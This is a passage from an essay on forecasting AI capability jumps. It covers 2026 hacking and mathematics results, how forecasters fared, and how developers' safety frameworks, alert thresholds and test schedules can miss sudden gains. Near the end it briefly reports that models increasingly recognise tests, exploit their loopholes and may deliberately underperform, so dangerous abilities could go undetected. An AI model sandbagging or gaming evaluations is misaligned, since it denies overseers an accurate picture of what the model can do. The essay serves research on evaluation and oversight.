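The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI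 found no benchmark for this ability that still had room for improvement. The size of the gain is therefore unclear even in hindsight, and forecasters had no good trend to extend beforehand.

Forecasters could have foreseen that AI would get better at hacking, but not when the gains would come. Every graded measure was rising, and AISI's two estimates both implied longer tasks each year, but the best available trends put the gains between about seven months and two years too late. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests one reason in *Claude Mythos #3*, where he argues that Mythos Preview is not a break in the trend if you allow for the time that had passed and for Anthropic's renewed ability to train larger models, but that this renewed ability was itself a break. If he is right, a forecast based on model size might have done better than one based on dates, but the forecaster would still have needed to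 know when a larger model was coming.

A modest lead over the trend can also have large practical effects if it carries models past the point where they become useful to attackers. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Mythos Preview finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* calls this a "dangerous threshold effect". Fox notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms, whereas the 2026 edition covered real attacks.

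### The mathematical results of 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute set a prize of $1 million for each of seven mathematics problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Until 2026, only one had been solved, by humans. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

The following month, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 other problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about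 as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that one sign error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that the steps were valid. On the day of the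 announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

### What forecasters had expected

Several groups had predicted when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The largest panel of specialists was the one described by Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. LEAP (2025), the panel's report on this round of questions, collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025. There were also public forecasts on the question site Metaculus and on a prediction market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*

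| Date of forecast | Who made it | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Prediction market | AI solves a Millennium problem | 31% before 2030 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus, 18 people | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | Median August 2035 |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP, median expert | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 61 people | Anyone solves the next one | Median September 2031 |
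| June 2026 | Metaculus, 17 people | Same as August 2025 | Median December 2035 |

All of these forecasts pointed to a much later date than September 2026. They could still have been reasonable, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Spreading the prediction market's 31% evenly over the months to 2030 gives about an 8% chance of a solution by September 2026. Spreading the expert panel's 60% the same way gives about 4% for the first year. One early success counts against forecasts this low but doesn't refute them. A second Millennium problem was solved two months after the first, which makes it more likely that the forecasts were badly wrong rather than unlucky.

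In August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was August 2035. Ten months later, after AI had produced its first significant results on open problems, the median was only four months later, in December 2035. With so few people taking part, this may only mean that nobody had revisited the question.

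Whether these forecasts were right depends on their exact wording. The Metaculus question requires that the AI worked independently and that a peer-reviewed journal published the result, so a proof announced in 2026 might not count until later, or at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe a heated dispute about how much of the Navier–Stokes solution was due to human mathematicians. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the Riemann proof took months of work guided by an expert. That proof clearly meets the expert panel's condition of substantial help, but probably not Metaculus's condition of independence.

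### What the earlier record could support

Developers measured progress in mathematics with a series of increasingly difficult tests. In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described how quickly models had moved through them, in a post quoted by Simon Willison. In 2024, developers were still reporting scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. A year later, models had nearly perfect scores on two sets of high-school competition problems, and an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown wrote that the Olympiad result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

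Anyone who looked at this record could have predicted that models would attempt research problems next. But the tests have no common unit, so the record doesn't show how much harder an open problem is than an Olympiad problem. Human working time could serve as a unit. Olympiad contestants have about an hour and a half per problem. If an open problem takes an expert a year, or 2,000 hours, the difference is about ten doublings. At the rate of METR's original trend, in which the length of problem that models could solve doubled every seven months, they would have reached open problems in about August 2031. Even if the length had doubled every four months, they would have reached them around the end of 2028.

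Both dates would have been too late, possibly because they assumed that a problem open for 80 years has had 80 years of work. Some long-open problems have had little attention, and some need an idea from another field that the specialists didn't know. For models with very broad knowledge, such problems may be much easier than their age suggests.

Better evidence arrived in 2026, when evaluators began testing models on research problems. First Proof was a set of ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a couple of them had been open for years before they were solved. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of OpenAI's ten attempts were likely correct and that one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. So by February 2026, a model could solve perhaps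 half of a set of research-level problems. Ten problems is a small sample, so the true rate for problems of this kind could easily have been 20% or 80%. But the score was well above zero, so forecasters could use it.

Announcements of solved problems were a less reliable guide. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that others had already published. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) contrasts this with May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model found a real counterexample to a conjecture Erdős had posed in 1946. Accepting the October claim would have dated the breakthrough seven months too early, though dismissing all such claims afterward might have meant missing it.

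Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more solutions to long-standing problems, a strong sign that further results were coming. But as Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions out of 20 attempts would lead to a very different forecast from ten out of 2,000. The October release gave the total, which provides a baseline of about 9% for later models, although the 372 include partial progress and OpenAI chose the problems.

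AI's success rate on a long list of open problems is a more useful measure than whether it has solved a particular famous one, because the rate can rise gradually. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such a list, which sorts unsolved problems by how significant mathematicians consider them. The list could show whether models are moving from minor problems to major ones, but a forecaster needs results from several generations of models to fit a trend.

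By August 2026, people could therefore foresee that AI would soon solve more open problems, and First Proof was probably the best public evidence for this. The pace was much harder to foresee. No dated forecast in the table assigned much probability to a Millennium problem being solved in 2026, and there was no evidence in the record that the model after next would handle hundreds of problems with one prompt each. The date of a famous proof also depends on how hard a company tries. Navier–Stokes took 88 hours, far more than the average for the October results, and the Riemann hypothesis took months. Nobody could have predicted what such an effort would achieve from a test score obtained on an ordinary evaluation budget.

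### A forecaster who changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave his views on AI timelines both before and after these gains. In July 2025, on the Limitless Podcast's *The Scaling Era of AI is Here* (2025), he gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. In November 2026, in his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier that year he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

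Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel says models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and were solving a Millennium problem three years later. He accepts that they have done best where results are easy to check, such as finding a counterexample, and have shown little sign of inventing new fields. But he thinks most AI research is also easy to check, because a developer can try an idea and see whether the model improves.

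That argument uses progress in one field to predict progress in another, and the record in mathematics does not directly support doing so. A proof checker gives a definite answer, whereas an experiment on a small model may not show what will happen in a large one. Patel also cites more direct evidence. After three months inside Anthropic, METR found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. This finding supports a prediction of faster progress, but not a prediction for a particular year.

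In March 2025, Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, warned of this kind of surprise in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He argued that extending past results works for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but not for tasks it cannot do at all. His example was a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which left out programming and mathematics. For tasks beyond current models, he proposed estimating difficulty from what the human brain needs to perform them. He also argued that scientific reasoning might be easier to automate than most economists assumed, because people have no especially efficient way of doing it.

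Erdil was right about the direction and why trends would miss it, but his method gives very wide ranges and no date for a particular ability. He still does not share Patel's view after the results of 2026. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

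## Warning thresholds and safety margins

Nobody can reliably forecast when a new ability will emerge, so developers depend on repeated tests to detect when a model is getting close to a dangerous ability. They explain how they will use the results in documents called safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these. Most describe capability levels that would pose a severe risk without stronger safeguards, and the developer compares its test results with those levels.

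Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it completes a certain cyberattack in half of its attempts. The developer tests its models every three months and sets an alert threshold of 10%, which leaves a safety margin of 40 percentage points. If success rates normally rise by 15 points in three months, a model that scores 12% triggers the alert, and the developer has more than six months to prepare safeguards. If the success rate can rise from 5% to 60% in three months, a model can become dangerous between two tests without first triggering the alert.

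### The frameworks in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, states its thresholds in words. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

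Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It says "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" may be sensible for AI research, but it has not set any.

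Google DeepMind has gone further towards a formal early alarm. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it planned "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold below a "critical capability level". The current version, 3.1, from April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" to cover significant risks that may appear below the critical level. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level triggers an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

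OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", one of which is biology and chemistry. OpenAI rates models as "high" or "critical" in each area. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to explain how it complies with new laws, but it says the older framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

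Some thresholds are hard to use as warnings because a developer can confirm only afterwards that they have been met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself. The threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time OpenAI could be sure that a model had met it, the faster progress would have been under way for months.

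The law requires little forecasting. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to justify the estimate. This comes close to requiring a forecast, but a company can comply by giving a wide range of dates.

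### Between two tests

An alert threshold works only if no model crosses the whole buffer between one test and the next. Developers rarely state this assumption, and there is little evidence for it. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found that most did not commit to a testing schedule. On this criterion, seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, including Google DeepMind (10%) and OpenAI (0%), while Anthropic scored 100%.

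The reviewers also looked for an allowance for improvements made after a test, ideally one based on how fast such improvements had come in the past. No company scored above 50%. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more often than it promises. The review also used an older Anthropic policy, which tied testing to both time and growth in compute.

Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become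 necessary. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

Whether a sixfold buffer is wide enough depends on how steeply success rises. The natural unit here is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. On a logistic curve, log-odds rise in a straight line. If a model succeeds half the time, a model trained with a sixth of the compute would do as follows:

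| Rise in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute | Smaller model's success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 16 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 69 |
| 8 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

A brief test of the smaller model would probably give a warning on the gentlest curve, but on the steepest, even a hundred attempts would probably all fail. The developer would need to know the steepness to choose the buffer, and the steepness is hard to estimate from models that score zero.

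### How much notice repeated attempts give

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the warning time in months. Suppose that log-odds rise by 1 a month as a developer improves its models, and that the ability becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate. If evaluators make n attempts, the success rate at which they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The time from that point to 50% is the notice they can expect if they test continuously. A single run of a frontier model on a cyber range costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000. At that price:

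| Attempts | Success rate p | Notice before 50% | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 months | $30,000 to $50,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 months | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.8 months | $3 million to $5 million |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 8.1 months | $30 million to $50 million |

Each additional 2.3 months of notice multiplies the cost of testing by ten. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could afford a thousand attempts at a task before a major release. Running that many for every version of every model on every dangerous task would be much harder to justify, and harder still for an outside evaluator.

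Evaluators test models at intervals, so they get less notice than they would from continuous testing. If they make ten attempts every six months, a model's success rate could be just below 26% at one test and reach 99% by the next. With a thousand attempts every six months, it could go from just below 0.3% to 55%. Ten attempts every month would have about the same worst case, with success reaching 49%, and would use less than a tenth as many attempts over a year. But the thousand-attempt tests would give nearly three months' notice on average, compared with about two weeks for the monthly ones.

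The assumed log-odds increase of 1 a month is illustrative, but it isn't absurdly fast. On AISI's 32-step range, complete attacks rose from 3 in ten attempts to 6 in ten between April and May 2026, a log-odds increase of about 1.25, with a large margin of error. If log-odds rose by 3 a month, all the notice times would be a third as long. If a model discovered a new method that made a lock-like task easy, its success rate could go from practically zero to nearly 100%, and there might be no warning in earlier attempts.

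Evaluators can get more information from each attempt by scoring milestones or giving hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that one attempt per problem with a hint ranked models of nearly equal ability as accurately as five attempts without one. Evaluators could therefore need far fewer attempts to notice that a new model is better than the last. The developer still could not predict how soon a model will succeed unaided, unless the relationship between hints and scale also holds for the dangerous task.

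### Scores that rise without a new model

The calculation also assumes that evaluators can get a model to perform as well as anyone else could. This assumption can be badly wrong. On Web of Lies, a new prompt raised PaLM's accuracy from chance to nearly perfect, so a developer that tested only the ordinary prompt would have found no sign of the ability.

The log-odds calculation shows how much weak elicitation can reduce warning time. Suppose a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, raises log-odds by 2, enough to turn a 12% success rate into 50%. Evaluators who make ten attempts with the old scaffold can expect to see a success once the model's success rate with that scaffold reaches about 26%. By then, an attacker with the better scaffold would succeed 72% of the time, so the warning would come nearly a month late instead of a month early.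 To get the month's notice back with the old scaffold, the evaluators would need about 65 attempts.

A larger computing budget can have a similar effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) gave frontier models far more tokens than usual, let them submit repeated answers, and summarised each model's earlier work when it became too long for the model to read. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by an average of 12 percentage points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also rose by about 12 points when the limit went from 64,000 to 5 million. Larger budgets added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark on which evaluators already allowed up to about 16 million tokens.

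The hacking results matter more for safety tests. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On AISI's 32-step range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. So these models could probably do more than the tests showed, even though most evaluators would consider the token budgets generous.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually benefited more from large budgets of inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. If evaluators keep the budget fixed to make results comparable over time, they may increasingly underestimate progress. The researchers recommend plotting performance against inference compute instead of reporting a single score.

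Some of the gains came from conditions that ordinary users may not have. In part of the study, models received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, answering repeatedly improved scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points instead of 9. A student working on an unsolved problem wouldn't have such feedback, but a hacker often would, because hackers can usually tell whether an attempt to enter a system worked. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so its exact size is also uncertain.

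Evaluators also have to divide their budget between making attempts longer and making more of them. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a fixed budget over several attempts helped most on questions that needed only an answer, and least on tasks such as programming, where the model builds on its earlier work. A thousand short attempts at a long cyberattack might therefore all fail even if a few very long ones would succeed. The notice table counts every attempt as equally informative, so it overstates how much short runs can reveal.

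Developers can miss simpler improvements too. In the same log, Anthropic reported that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model deliberately does badly, giving it more attempts may not help.

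### Earlier alarms and simpler triggers

Developers can gain time by setting a warning threshold for a skill that a model needs before it can do the dangerous task. A developer worried about automated attacks on companies could track whether models can write working exploits or move between computers on a network. Such skills may be cheaper to test, and some appear years earlier. METR's template for less advanced developers begins with low-cost tests and includes "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones.

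An alarm based on a precursor skill fails if a model gains the dangerous ability without first gaining that skill, or if the skill is common and harmless. For example, a skill that every good programmer needs would set off the alarm for nearly every new model. Developers could reduce false alarms by combining signs, as Howe did, but for most dangerous abilities nobody has established which skills come first or how long before the dangerous ability they appear.

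Rules based on compute or general ability don't require naming a precursor. A developer knows its planned compute before training starts and can forecast loss accurately. Evaluators also can't underestimate compute by choosing a bad prompt. But models trained with the same compute can differ in how dangerous they are. A compute limit would delay some harmless models and miss a smaller one trained specifically for hacking. So I think compute is more useful for deciding when to run careful tests than for deciding whether a model is safe.

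With a wide buffer, the developer adds safeguards when it can no longer rule out danger, without waiting for proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Anthropic took a similar approach to AI research in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required subjective judgements. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

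Staged release limits the harm if the tests were wrong. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. A small group of trusted users can also find abilities that the evaluators missed, because they make many more attempts and try more methods. Staged release offers little protection if someone steals the model, or if the danger comes from the developer's internal use. The delay also lasts only as long as the developer is willing to wait, and a rival may release a similar model sooner.

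### False alarms and missed ones

All of these measures will sometimes delay or restrict a safe model. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 model versions are dangerous, and that an alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off for 10% of the safe ones. It would catch 45 dangerous versions, miss 5 and raise 95 false alarms. About two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong, but it would still be worth having if missing a dangerous model is more than about twice as harmful as a false alarm.

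A false alarm that triggers more testing or a filter on biology questions wastes some money and frustrates some legitimate researchers. One that triggers a pause in training could lose a company its lead and delay useful products. A missed alarm could lead to a major cyberattack, or to a biological weapon that nobody can call back once it is released. So it makes sense to set a low threshold for measures that do little harm if the alarm is false and a higher one for measures that do more, which is roughly the purpose of Google DeepMind's two levels.

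False alarms do harm less directly. Companies may weaken or abandon a policy that they find too demanding, and later alarms then give little protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

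### The case for relying on general trends

Some people think that developers don't need special alarms for sudden gains, because general ability has improved gradually and dangerous abilities depend on it. They accept that success on one task may rise steeply, but expect the general trend to show roughly when. Chess supports this view. Over about four decades, chess programs gained roughly 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected score. A program 400 points behind a human champion would score about 9% on average. At that pace, it would draw level after eight years and score 91% after sixteen. Anyone following the ratings could have predicted this change, even though it might seem sudden to the champion.

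Forecasters can estimate when a game-playing program will start beating champions, even while it loses every game to them, because its results against weaker opponents give it a rating they can compare with the champions' ratings. Tests with tasks of many lengths or levels of difficulty can rate AI models in the same way. But forecasters can't place a dangerous task on that scale if they don't know how much general ability it requires. Nobody knows this for breaking a particular cipher or designing a new pathogen, and the answer may change when someone finds a better method.

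The general trend is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Someone who trusts smooth trends could reasonably accept a narrow buffer while the trend holds and the dangerous task resembles ones that models already do. The case for a narrow buffer is much weaker when no model has completed the task, because the same trend is consistent with success next month or many years from now.
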